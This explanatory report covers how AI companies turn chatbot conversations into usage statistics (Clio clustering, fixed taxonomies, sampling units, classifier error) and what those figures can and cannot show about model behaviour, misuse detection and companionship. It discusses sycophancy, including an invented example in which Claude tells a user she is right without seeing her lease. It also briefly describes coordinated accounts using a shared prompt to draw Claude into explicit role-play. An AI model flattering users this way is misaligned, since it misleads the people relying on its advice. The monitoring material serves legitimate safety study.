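# What AI usage statistics can and cannot show about model behaviour and harm

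## How conversations are turned into usage statistics

AI usage statistics describe what people do with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that run the chatbots hold the conversations, and since 2024 some have published percentages from samples of a million or more, such as the share of conversations about programming or relationships. Researchers and journalists quote these figures because few other sources exist. Many readers also treat the size of a group of conversations as a measure of how a model behaves or how much harm it does. Whether a figure supports that use depends on how the company produced it.

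*Clio* (2024), the post that introduced Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations with its model Claude, reports for example that the largest category, "Web and mobile application development", made up over 10% of a million conversations. The *unit of count* is the conversation, so a person who opened twenty of them counts twenty times, and a single question counts the same as an afternoon of debugging. The sample covers only the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, over eight days in October 2024. A language model read the conversations, grouped them and named the category. The 10% is a *prevalence*, the share of messages, conversations or users that fall into a category, and does not show whether the code worked.

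Anthropic used a model to read the conversations because people tell chatbots private things, some of the content distresses human reviewers, and no team could read millions of messages a day.

### Clio, step by step

An invented conversation illustrates the procedure. Marta, who runs a bakery in a small town, pastes in a letter from her landlord raising her rent by 30% and asks Claude what it means. She then asks for a reply to send, and then for a firmer one. In her fourth message, she says that she has been lying awake over it and that her husband would rather just pay, and she asks whether she is being unreasonable. Claude tells her she is clearly in the right, although she has never shared the lease.

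The first step is sampling, for which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used two methods in *Clio*, the research paper behind the post. For the 10% figure, they drew conversations at random, so Marta's had the same chance of being included as any other. For a comparison between languages, they drew individual model replies, then kept only the latest drawn reply from each conversation and everything before it. Marta's conversation contains four model replies, so this method is nearly four times as likely to include it as a conversation with one. If only the second reply is drawn, the analysis leaves out everything after it, including her mention of her sleep.

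Next, Clio extracts *facets*, each of which is one attribute of a conversation. A short program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, Clio gives the transcript to a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, with a question. The question behind the 10% figure was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" Under the prompt, the model must answer in no more than two sentences, leave out names and other proper nouns, and assume neither good nor bad faith. For Marta's conversation, the answer might be to draft a firm reply to a landlord about a rent increase for a small business. That leaves out her name and town, as Anthropic intended, and probably also her worry, as a side effect. When Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries by hand, the main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests. In this report, a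 *summarising model* is any model that writes the summaries, labels or scores that analysts then count. The clustering cannot recover details that this model leaves out.

Some facets need no clustering. According to Anthropic, Anthropic Insights, a later tool for outside research partners, tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numeric questions and clusters only the open-ended answers.

Clio turns each open-ended summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that fixes its position in a space where sentences of similar meaning lie close together. Marta's summary lands near other people's letters to landlords and a long way from requests to fix a website. An algorithm called k-means then cuts the space into k groups, with k chosen by the analyst. It starts from k centre points, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries,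 and repeats. The quantity it reduces is the total squared distance

D = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and cᵢ is the centre nearest to it. Every summary ends up in exactly one group, however badly it fits.

Tamkin and colleagues describe their data as a continuum of conversation types, so the algorithm places boundaries between clusters where the data has no clear gaps. They keep k, the number of clusters, secret because anyone who knew it could estimate how much coordinated abuse would pass without forming its own cluster. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research paper that rebuilt a simplified Clio, set k to give about 150 conversations per cluster. At that setting, a million conversations would yield about 6,700 clusters with an average size of 0.015% of the total.

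A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each group. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the group and the 50 closest summaries from outside, so that the name distinguishes the group from its neighbours. Marta's group might be named "Draft letters disputing rent increases". The result is a *usage cluster*, a group of conversations that software has sorted together by similarity and a model has named. In a cluster of 150 conversations, the name applies to all of them, although the model received summaries of only 50.

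Nobody wants to browse thousands of titles, so Clio builds a hierarchy on top. It embeds the titles and descriptions, sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. (The prompt contains a slight preference for category names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, since safety staff use the tool too.) Claude merges near-duplicates, puts every cluster under the one parent that fits it best, and renames each parent to match what it received. With L levels in all, the target number of clusters n shrinks by a constant ratio from one level to the next:

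nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

In a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top, each step up multiplies the number of groups by the same ratio. That ratio is the square root of 10/1,000, or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 groups.

Marta's cluster might be grouped under "Assist with tenancy and property matters" and then under a top category for legal help. The whole cluster, including her letter, could just as easily have gone under business correspondence. The top categories can be very mixed. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user's question about epistemology and another's about graphics-chip use during model training both land in "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Clio did recover the broad topics of an artificial test set with 94%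 accuracy, so a mixed category is more likely to be vague than wrong.

Privacy filters apply throughout the process. The model is instructed to leave out private details when it writes summaries and cluster titles. An *aggregation threshold* hides from analysts any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts; Anthropic has not published the minimums. If every letter in Marta's cluster had come from one property agent using one account, the cluster would be hidden. Finally, a model scores the remaining titles and descriptions for identifying detail and removes the ones that fail. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the raw text, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

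Thresholds exclude more data when analysts cross one facet with another, because each combination holds fewer people. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a trade-site account of aggregates that Anthropic gave to outside researchers, describes minimums for these combinations as well as for clusters.

Liu and colleagues object that Clio's privacy protection is heuristic because it depends on a model following its prompt, and a future model may do this less well. Their alternative offers *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of any output. Part of the method is to add random noise to each cluster's size and skip clusters whose noisy size falls below a cut-off. This makes the counts less accurate, since the noise can push a small cluster below the cut-off or an empty one above it.

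### Sorting into a fixed list

A *taxonomy* is a set of defined categories for sorting conversations. Clio produces its taxonomy at the end of its analysis, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, starts with one. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that lists 24 categories, such as "translation" and "computer programming", with examples of each. They had the model GPT-5 mini choose exactly one category for each message, then grouped the categories into seven topics.

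The model labels one user message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. If a conversation contains several requests, the prompt instructs it to label the last one. Marta's conversation could therefore be counted under different topics, depending on which message is sampled. If that message is her request for a reply to the landlord, the label is personal writing, under the topic Writing. If it is her fourth message, the likely label is relationships and personal reflection, under Self-Expression, because the prompt's examples for that category include a user who reports feeling worried. Clio would probably have classified the whole conversation as a letter.

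Usage statistics also depend on whether they count messages, conversations or people. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations, took one message from each, and reweighted the results to match the total number of messages sent each day. Unless some further weight corrects for length, a conversation of a hundred messages counts as much as a conversation of two on the same day. They also use the units inconsistently, attributing nearly 80% of "conversations" to the three largest topics in the abstract and nearly 78% of "messages" in the conclusion. Counting people changes the sample again. Anthropic, in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), began with a million conversations and had roughly 639,000 left after filtering for unique users, so more than a third of the original sample was additional conversations from people already included.

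A fixed list has real advantages. The definitions stay put from one month to the next, at least on paper, and people can label the same messages to check the model. The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Chatterji and colleagues tried their prompts on 149 WildChat messages. On whether a message was related to work, the model scored 0.83 against the most common human label. On the seven topics it scored 0.56, and pairs of human annotators averaged only 0.47 with each other. So a good part of the disagreement lies in the categories themselves. The model's confusions were mostly between Seeking Information and Practical Guidance, which are two of the three largest topics in the published chart.

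Kappa is also a poor guide to how well a classifier counts something rare. The useful measures for that are *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it flags, and *specificity*, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are true cases, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 900 true cases and 9,990 non-cases. Its *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, is about 8%. An analyst who counted flags would report a prevalence of 1.1% when the true figure is 0.1%.

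A fixed list of categories includes only uses that somebody thought of, so a new kind of use ends up in "other" or in the closest category. Clio is designed largely to find uses that nobody listed, but the trade-off is that its category boundaries can differ from one run to the next.

### What the size of a cluster depends on

The analyst makes two choices that affect every cluster. The first is the facet, the feature by which conversations are grouped. If the analyst groups them by task, Marta's conversation is placed with other requests for letters. If the analyst groups them by subject, it is placed with questions about commercial rent, many from people who didn't want a letter. Tamkin and colleagues mention prompting style as another possible facet, which might place her conversation with those of everyone who pastes in a document and asks for revisions. The same conversations therefore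 produce different clusters and percentages depending on the facet.

The other choice is the number of groups, k. A larger k separates letters about rent from letters about repairs, while a smaller k merges them into one cluster that looks like a major use of the product. The number of categories at the top of the hierarchy matters in the same way. If Clio had put web and mobile development in separate categories, the same conversations would have produced two smaller figures instead of the headline figure of over 10%.

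Published figures show this effect. Three of Chatterji and colleagues' seven topics cover nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common covered 24% of sampled conversations. The products and their users do differ, but ten tasks out of 3,000 will nearly always cover a smaller share of use than three topics out of seven, so these figures don't show that ChatGPT's users are more alike than Claude's.

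Cluster sizes can also mislead when one behaviour is spread over several clusters. Tamkin and colleagues say in a footnote that their clusters are not guaranteed to be unique, and that other clusters may describe the same behaviour with a different mix of languages. Disputes like Marta's could appear in "Draft letters disputing rent increases", "Advise small businesses on lease negotiations" and "Write formal complaint letters". Counting only the first cluster would miss some of them, while adding all three would include unrelated conversations, such as complaints about airlines. To estimate how common rent disputes are, it is better to define what counts as one and classify every conversation in the sample as a rent dispute or not, allowing for the classifier errors described above.

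### Requests, replies and consequences

Even a perfect count of conversations about rent disputes would measure only what users ask for. How the model responds and what happens to people afterwards have to be measured separately.

Marta asked for help with a landlord, and Claude told her she was clearly right without having seen the lease. The task facet records the request but not that behaviour. Finding the behaviour takes a different question, such as whether the reply agreed with the user on too little evidence. The *model behaviour rate* is how often a model acts in a given way when a given kind of situation arises, so its denominator is the number of such situations, not all traffic. Marta may then have sent the letter and won, or lost her premises, or closed the window and paid. Clio cannot show which, because it covers only conversations, which Tamkin and colleagues list among its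 fundamental limits. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had lacked visibility into effects outside user sessions, and reports first findings from a survey launched in April to help fill the gap. A survey provides useful evidence of what people believe has changed for them, but it does not observe the outcomes directly.

Requests and behaviour combine in a simple formula. The overall rate of a behaviour is the sum, over all topics, of each topic's share of conversations times the rate of the behaviour within that topic:

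R = Σₜ sₜ × rₜ

Anthropic's guidance study used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy, roughly telling people what they want to hear. Willison (2026) quoted the rates on his weblog as 9% of guidance conversations overall, 38% of those on spirituality and 25% of those on relationships. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that spirituality made up under 5% of guidance conversations and relationships about three times as much. If those shares were 4% and 12%, spirituality would contribute 0.04 × 0.38, or 1.5 percentage points of the 9, and relationships would contribute 3. The remaining 4.5 points, half of all sycophantic conversations, would come from the other 84% of guidance conversations, where the average rate would be only about 5%.

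The formula also shows how a total can change while the model stays the same. If spirituality's share of conversations doubled to 8% and the other topics shrank in proportion, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 10.2%. This is a *composition change*, in which the mix of users or topics changes but behaviour within each group does not. A total can also shift through *concept drift*, when a label comes to cover different things over time, for instance because a newer classifier applies a stricter definition of flattery.

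Harm needs more terms. Expected harm is the number of cases, times the chance that a case leads to harm, times the severity of that harm:

H = N × p × S

*Severity* means how bad an outcome is for those affected, regardless of how often it occurs. For example, bad advice might have a one in 10,000 chance of wasting someone's afternoon in each of 100,000 conversations, and a one in 50 chance of putting someone in hospital in each of 500 others. The expected number of people harmed is ten in each group. If a hospital stay counts as 100 times worse than a wasted afternoon, the expected harm is 10 in the large group and 1,000 in the small one, although the large group would take up 200 times as much room on a usage chart. The figure of 100 is a value judgement that can't be derived from any number of chat logs.

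Usage statistics can help estimate N if the cases are common enough to detect; Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for rare patterns, however consequential. Estimates of the chance and severity of harm have to come from other sources, such as follow-up studies or clinical records. According to ThePrint, Anthropic had not made sycophancy about spirituality a priority because far more conversations are about relationships. Given the numbers above, focusing on relationships is a reasonable way to reduce the number of sycophantic conversations. It would also be the best way to reduce harm only if a flattering tarot reading and flattering advice about a marriage do about the same damage, which conversation counts can't show.

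## Clusters that exposed spam networks and misfiring filters on Claude

Cluster analysis is most reliable for checking whether a pattern exists, when someone can read the conversations to confirm it. Anthropic's safety staff used Clio this way in 2024, on models the company has since replaced. They found coordinated abuse that no single conversation revealed, as well as safety filters that flagged harmless conversations.

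### Many accounts, one request

In late September 2024, according to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic identified a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines. It found them through a large cluster of requests for search keywords, all on the same topic and spread over many accounts. Marketers routinely ask for such keywords to help web pages rank higher in search results, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Authorised members of its Trust and Safety team investigated the accounts, concluded that they were abusing the service together, and removed them.

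A filter that checks one exchange at a time would have had nothing to flag here, because the evidence was the similarity between conversations. Clustering reveals that similarity even when the operators vary the wording. Tamkin and colleagues say simple text matching would have missed the formats used in several of the abuse attempts they found.

Staff also need to trace clusters to the accounts behind them. For safety work, Anthropic therefore drops two of the privacy protections it applies to its published statistics: the aggregation thresholds and the final check that removes clusters with identifying detail. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results, which can be linked to individual accounts.

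Readers of published statistics can't make that check. The keyword cluster came from many accounts, so it would probably have passed the threshold for a public chart, where it would have looked like a popular marketing task. Counting accounts instead of conversations would not have helped much, because one operator can control many accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues describe two more cases. In one, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. This content breaks Anthropic's rules, but the company generally does not remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the other case, a large amount of traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude without permission. A public analysis might have hidden that cluster because it involved so few accounts.

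Staff also used Clio when they did not know what to look for. After Anthropic launched a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, they clustered a large sample of computer-use conversations. Before the US elections that year, a small model classified each conversation by whether it related to American politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and Clio clustered the ones that did. Many of the clusters were benign, such as explanations of the political system. Others led staff to run Clio again, do some manual review and remove accounts where they found violations. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. These removals show what staff found and acted on. They are not an estimate of how people misused Claude during the campaign.

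In these cases, people confirmed that a pattern existed by checking the accounts and conversations. They did not need to know what share of traffic the keyword requests made up, or whether a different number of clusters would have split the group in two. If the algorithm had put a genuine marketer's request in the same cluster, a reviewer could have set it aside, whereas the same error in a published percentage would reach readers uncorrected.

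Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) presented Clio as a way to find malicious users. Tamkin and colleagues more cautiously call its outputs leads that need further validation, and say that Anthropic does not take automated action on clusters alone. They don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so the cases show that the method can find real abuse, but not how often investigating a suspicious cluster does.

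### Later uses, alongside other methods

A cluster covers many users but gives little information about any one of them. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described a companion method for Anthropic's safety staff. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises those summaries, usually for a single user. In their example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The request could be a test of the website or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and one request is not enough to tell which.

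The resulting report cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report points to abuse, they read those interactions and a random sample, in case the model cited only examples that fit its conclusion. The method flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, although the instructions had not listed that harm. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen by then was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

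*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes investigations that ended in bans. In the most novel case, an operator ran more than 100 social media accounts with political personas for paying clients, and used Claude to decide when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. Anthropic credits Clio, hierarchical summarisation and its filters jointly, so the report is evidence that investigators found clusters useful, but it does not show what they would have missed without clusters.

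By August 2025, Anthropic had divided the work more clearly. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Clio measures use across broad topics and informs the design of safeguards, while hierarchical summarisation looks for problems at the account level. A threat intelligence team studies the most severe misuse, partly with data from outside the company.

One case shows why investigators need that outside data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In DeepSeek's case,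 it also pointed to shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Similar prompts can suggest that accounts belong together, but identifying who runs them takes evidence from outside the conversations.

Anthropic has also used clusters to build tests. According to an online index of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, clusters of real usage informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's task preferences. Here, too, the result came from the test that the clusters helped build.

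Like cluster sizes, published cases of misuse are a poor measure of how common misuse is. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. If one report included ten such cases and the next included five, that would not show that misuse had halved.

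### Comparing filters with a concern score

Clusters can also help to find faults in the safety filters themselves. These filters are classifiers, models that decide whether a conversation appears to break a rule. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with a second measure on 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. A Claude model gave each conversation a *concern score* from 1 to 5. The prompt's example of a 1 was a friendly chat about favourite books, and its example of a 5 was an explicit threat of violence or illegal activity. (The main text of the paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, while the appendix names the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.)

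Each cluster then had a flag rate, which was the share of its conversations that the filters flagged, and an average concern score. The correlation between the two across clusters was 0.71, where 1 would mean a perfect rising straight-line relationship and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so a straight line accounts for roughly half of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

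The correlation measures agreement about clusters, so it does not show whether the filters and the scorer pick out the same conversations. Suppose the filters flag 30 of the 100 conversations in a cluster and the scorer gives a 5 to 30 different ones. The cluster would look worrying on both measures, even though they had no flagged conversations in common.

The useful clusters are the ones far from the line. Where the filters flagged many conversations and the concern score was low, Tamkin and colleagues looked for false alarms. They found several kinds:

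- Job seekers asked for advice on their own résumés. These contain a lot of personal information, which is also common in attempts to track or target someone.
- Programmers asked about security and networking.
- Players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons discussed combat statistics, which are full of weapons, attacks and damage.
- Users asked for help in choosing a profile picture.

A cluster of wrongly flagged résumés shows a systematic error, often with a cause that engineers can fix, whereas a reviewer who saw only one might attribute it to chance.

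High concern scores combined with low flag rates suggested that the filters had missed violations. The filters often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's rules covered them. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content" and 31% in one titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

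These figures would measure the filters' sensitivity only if every conversation in each cluster was a violation. In that case, the filters would have missed 40% of violations in the first cluster and 69% in the second. Suppose that the role-play cluster held 1,000 conversations and that all 310 flags were correct. The filters missed 590 violations if 900 of the conversations broke the rules, but only 90 if 400 did. The phrase "sensitive themes" could describe either situation.

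A missed flag also does not mean that Claude produced harmful text. Tamkin and colleagues point out that Claude may have refused, and that their comparison left out other filters Anthropic runs.

### What a disagreement can settle

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the *ground truth*, or correct answer, when they labelled the filters' disagreements with it as false alarms or misses. This choice has some support, since people rated 200 conversations on the same scale and the correlation between their ranking and the model's was 0.84.

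That test supports using the score as a rough guide to where problems lie, but it gives less reason to trust the score over a filter when the two disagree about a particular conversation. Half of the 200 conversations came from traffic that Anthropic's systems had already flagged, so the sample probably contained many more worrying cases than ordinary use does. A mixture of alarming and harmless conversations is easier to rank than a set in which nearly everything is harmless. A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure the level of the scores, so a model that rated most conversations slightly too high could still do well. The scorer is a Claude model, and Anthropic also builds the filters from Claude models, so they may share blind spots.

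The two measures also differ in purpose, since a filter checks for rule violations and the scorer rates how concerning a conversation is "from a safety perspective". The scoring prompt gives potential self-harm as an example of a 4. Someone who tells Claude about thoughts of self-harm may need help urgently without having broken any rule, so a high score and no flag could both be correct.

A disagreement therefore shows staff where to look, but somebody still has to read the conversations to find out which measure is right. The answer is fairly obvious from the topic for the game statistics, but for the role-play cluster it depends on what the users and Claude wrote. Tamkin and colleagues do not describe a separate human review of each disputed cluster.

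Even agreement between the two measures doesn't prove that a cluster is harmless. The spam network's requests for keywords would presumably have received a concern score of 1 and no flags, placing them among the clusters rated low on both measures. Job-related writing can be misleading in the same way. In one of the 2025 cases, Anthropic found people posing as hiring managers who asked Claude to make their messages sound like a native speaker's. Individually, many of those requests could pass for ordinary editing.

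The missing evidence is human judgements of both flagged and unflagged conversations from the cluster, made by reviewers who can't see the results of either measure. If reviewers read 100 random conversations from the role-play cluster and found 50 violations, of which the filters had flagged 30, the filters' estimated sensitivity there would be 60%, even though they had flagged only about a third of the cluster. Sumers and colleagues did a similar check on their own method, comparing its harm labels with human reviewers' judgements and then revising the prompt to improve the labels.

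## Why three studies disagree on how common AI companionship is

Three studies published in 2025 gave very different answers about how often people turn to chatbots for company or emotional support. Marc Zao-Sanders's *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025*, published in Harvard Business Review in April, ranked therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, published in June, reported that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning they had an emotional or psychological purpose, and that under 0.5% were companionship or roleplay. In September, Chatterji and colleagues, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% concerned games and role play.

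The two companies' figures are close, but the studies counted different things. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) treats the figures as measurements of the same quantity, giving "approximately 3%" as the share of interactions on platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude that involve emotional support.

| | Zao-Sanders | Chatterji and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reddit, Quora and online articles | ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans | Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans |
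| Dates | Published April 2025 | 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025 | 6 to 18 April 2025 |
| Sample | Descriptions of use, gathered by hand | About 1.1 million conversations, one message from each | 4,459,238 conversations |
| Left out | Any use that nobody described online | Users who were under 18, logged out or opted out of model training; deleted conversations; deactivated or banned accounts; business and education plans | From the affective count only: content creation, and roleplay with fewer than four user messages |
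| Unit of count | A described use | A message | A conversation |
| Result | Therapy and companionship ranked first | 1.9% and 0.4% | 2.9%, of which companionship and roleplay under 0.5% |

### Why companionship can top a list of online posts

Zao-Sanders worked from what people write about chatbots in public. Chatterji and colleagues believe this method probably gave an unrepresentative picture. Someone who has started confiding in a chatbot every night is more likely to post about it than someone who asked one to shorten an email.

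Suppose that 2% of chatbot use is for company or support, and that people are ten times as likely to post about it as about any other use. Its share of posts is then

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 17%

The factor of ten is invented, but even a moderate difference in people's willingness to post could move a minor use to the top of the list.

The top-ranked use may also account for only a small share of traffic. On a list as detailed as Anthropic's, which has 3,000 work tasks, a use with 2% or 3% of the traffic would rank near the top, and a category that combined two uses, such as therapy and companionship, would rank higher than either alone.

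Unlike the companies' data, online posts can describe any product. They are also a reasonable guide to which uses people find worth talking about. Puck reports that the 2026 edition of Zao-Sanders's series drew over 12,000 use cases from a year of social media posts. The top ten included relationship guidance, tarot readings, fan fiction and "fun and nonsense", whereas ChatGPT's logs are filled with editing, tutoring and how-to advice. Differences in how willing people are to post about each use could explain much of the gap.

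### What the companies' categories include

Neither of the ChatGPT figures isolates companionship. The 1.9% is the share of messages that Chatterji and colleagues used a prompt to classify as discussing personal reflections or seeking advice on relationships and feelings. The prompt's examples for this category include "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do" and a question about what to do for a tenth anniversary. A request for anniversary gift ideas, however, goes under creative ideation.

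Several messages that a lonely person might send belong elsewhere, according to the prompt's own examples:

- "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" goes under games and role play.
- "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" goes under greetings and chitchat.
- "Give me tips for reducing stress" goes under health, fitness, beauty or self-care.
- A question in French about whether the model has feelings goes under asking about the model.

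The 0.4% for games and role play therefore counts AI girlfriends together with word games and other role play, such as dungeon masters and Klingons. Both published figures exclude greetings and chitchat, although small talk is a large part of most friendships. The model also labelled fewer messages as Self-Expression, the broader topic that contains all three categories, than human annotators did. This suggests the true share is somewhat higher, but the test had only 149 messages, too few to estimate by how much.

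Chatterji and colleagues also sorted the messages in OpenAI's data into Asking, Doing and Expressing, and a much larger share, 11%, were Expressing. In its summary of the research, OpenAI describes these as "usually involving personal reflection, exploration, and play", and calls self-expression a niche activity. The 11% is no better as a measure of companionship, because the category includes any message that asks for neither information nor a task, presumably even a plain "thanks", and excludes the message from the man asking what to do about his angry wife.

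Anthropic gives its definitions in the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first judged whether a conversation's main purpose was to generate content, such as a blog post, a cover letter or a non-interactive story. It also chose every label that applied from six affective categories (counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay) and "other". Companionship means that the user seeks friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or mutual emotional connection from Claude or a character it plays.

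Most affective conversations were coaching or interpersonal advice, so the 2.9% mainly reflects people seeking advice about their lives. Whether that counts as companionship depends on the definition. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, uses "AI companionship" to cover personal advice, emotional support and roleplay. By that definition, about 2.9% of the conversations in Anthropic's data are companionship, but the share is less than 0.5% by Anthropic's own narrower definition, even with roleplay included.

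Labels can also overlap. In every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations were also labelled as interpersonal advice, so adding up the categories would count many conversations twice. ChatGPT's categories add up to 100% because each message has only one label.

Anthropic excluded content creation from its count of affective conversations after finding many requests in a pilot study for things like advertisements for coaching businesses, which mention emotional support without anyone seeking it. It kept those conversations in the total, so the 2.9% is 131,484 affective conversations divided by all 4,459,238. If content creation made up a third of the sample, the affective share of the remaining conversations would be about 4.4%. Both percentages would be correct, but a reader who knows that Anthropic "excluded" content creation could easily assume that the published 2.9% leaves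 those conversations out of the total.

Some classification errors inflate the figures. Anthropic found mental health professionals using Claude for clinical paperwork among the counselling conversations, and says that a companionship cluster titled "navigate romantic relationship challenges" may be interpersonal advice instead. Anthropic also excluded some topics on purpose, which lowers the figures. In a separate sample of 116,015 conversations, Claude judged which ones were emotionally significant to the user, and 14% of those fit none of the six categories. Many of these were about medical information, dreams or poetry, which Anthropic excluded because it regards them as information-seeking. A user asking about a frightening diagnosis might not think of it that way and might also want emotional support.

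Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and says that its figure of under 0.1% for such roleplay reflects this. The exclusions in the ChatGPT study could also make its 1.9% figure too low, if people are more likely to delete intimate conversations or to opt out of model training before having them.

### How each study would count one conversation

An invented example illustrates these differences. Daniel, a nurse, opens a chat to ask whether he should apply for a job as a ward manager. He sends 40 messages over one evening. The first ten are about the job and the next six are about his cover letter. He then spends 12 messages on a falling-out with his sister and how bad he feels about it. In the last 12, he chats about his day, asks the chatbot about its day, and says it is nice to have someone to talk to.

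Had he done this on ChatGPT, the label would have depended on which of his messages Chatterji and colleagues drew. The probable outcomes are:

| Part of the conversation | Likely label | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| The job | How-to advice | 25% |
| The cover letter | Personal writing or communication | 15% |
| His sister | Relationships and personal reflection | 30% |
| His day | Greetings and chitchat | 30% |

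There is a 30% chance that the conversation counts toward the 1.9%, and it would do so through the messages about his sister. The part that most resembles companionship would probably count toward neither published figure.

On Claude, the whole conversation would count once. Content creation was not its main purpose, so it would pass the first filter and probably be labelled as coaching, interpersonal advice and companionship. It would then count toward both the 2.9% and the figure of under 0.5%. But if Daniel had spent 30 of the 40 messages on the cover letter, the model might have classed the conversation as content creation, and the affective count would not have included his loneliness.

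Zao-Sanders counts Daniel only if he writes about the evening online. Daniel is more likely to post that a chatbot kept him company than that it improved his cover letter.

Conversations like Daniel's happen in real use. Anthropic noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had come for something else. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that emotional support often emerges from ordinary tasks. *Digital Companionship* (2025), which compared users of ChatGPT with users of the companion app Replika, found that people on both often moved fluidly between companionship and practical help. A method that allows several labels per conversation can record this mixture, but not how much of the conversation each label covers.

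### From a share of messages to a number of people

Small shares of a very large total are large numbers. In the week to 26 June 2025, people sent ChatGPT an average of 2,627 million messages a day on its consumer plans. If 1.9% of them concerned relationships and personal reflection, that is

0.019 × 2,627 million ≈ 50 million messages a day

Games and role play would add roughly another 10 million. The conversion is rough because the shares cover more than a year of use, while the total covers one week and includes messages from people the study left out of its sample, such as teenagers.

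The total had been 451 million a year earlier. If the share had been 4% then and 1.9% in June 2025, the number of such messages would still have risen from 18 million to 50 million a day. The practice can therefore grow quickly even as its share of messages falls. We can't do the same calculation for Claude from the published sample, because Anthropic gives the number of conversations it sampled but not how many took place.

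The 50 million could also be too low if conversations about personal matters are longer than others. Since the study drew one message per conversation, the 1.9% may be closer to a share of conversations than of messages. If 1.9% of conversations were about relationships and averaged 30 messages, while all others averaged six, relationships would account for nearly 9% of messages.

Even an exact count of messages would not show how many people sent them. Fifty million a day is 350 million a week. If each person sent one such message a week, 350 million people would be sending them, half of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time, and asking ChatGPT about a relationship would be a common, occasional habit. If each person sent 100 a day, the messages would come from 500,000 people, a small group who might be deeply attached to ChatGPT.

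Anthropic checked for heavy use and found that users averaged no more than 1.15 sampled conversations in any affective category. It concludes that a few heavy users did not drive its results, but notes that such users may still exist. The average is little help in estimating how many there are, because a random sample catches only some of each person's conversations. Suppose Anthropic had sampled one conversation in 100, and every user in a category had one such conversation a day for the 13 days. The users who appeared in the sample would average only about 1.06 sampled conversations each, although each had actually had 13.

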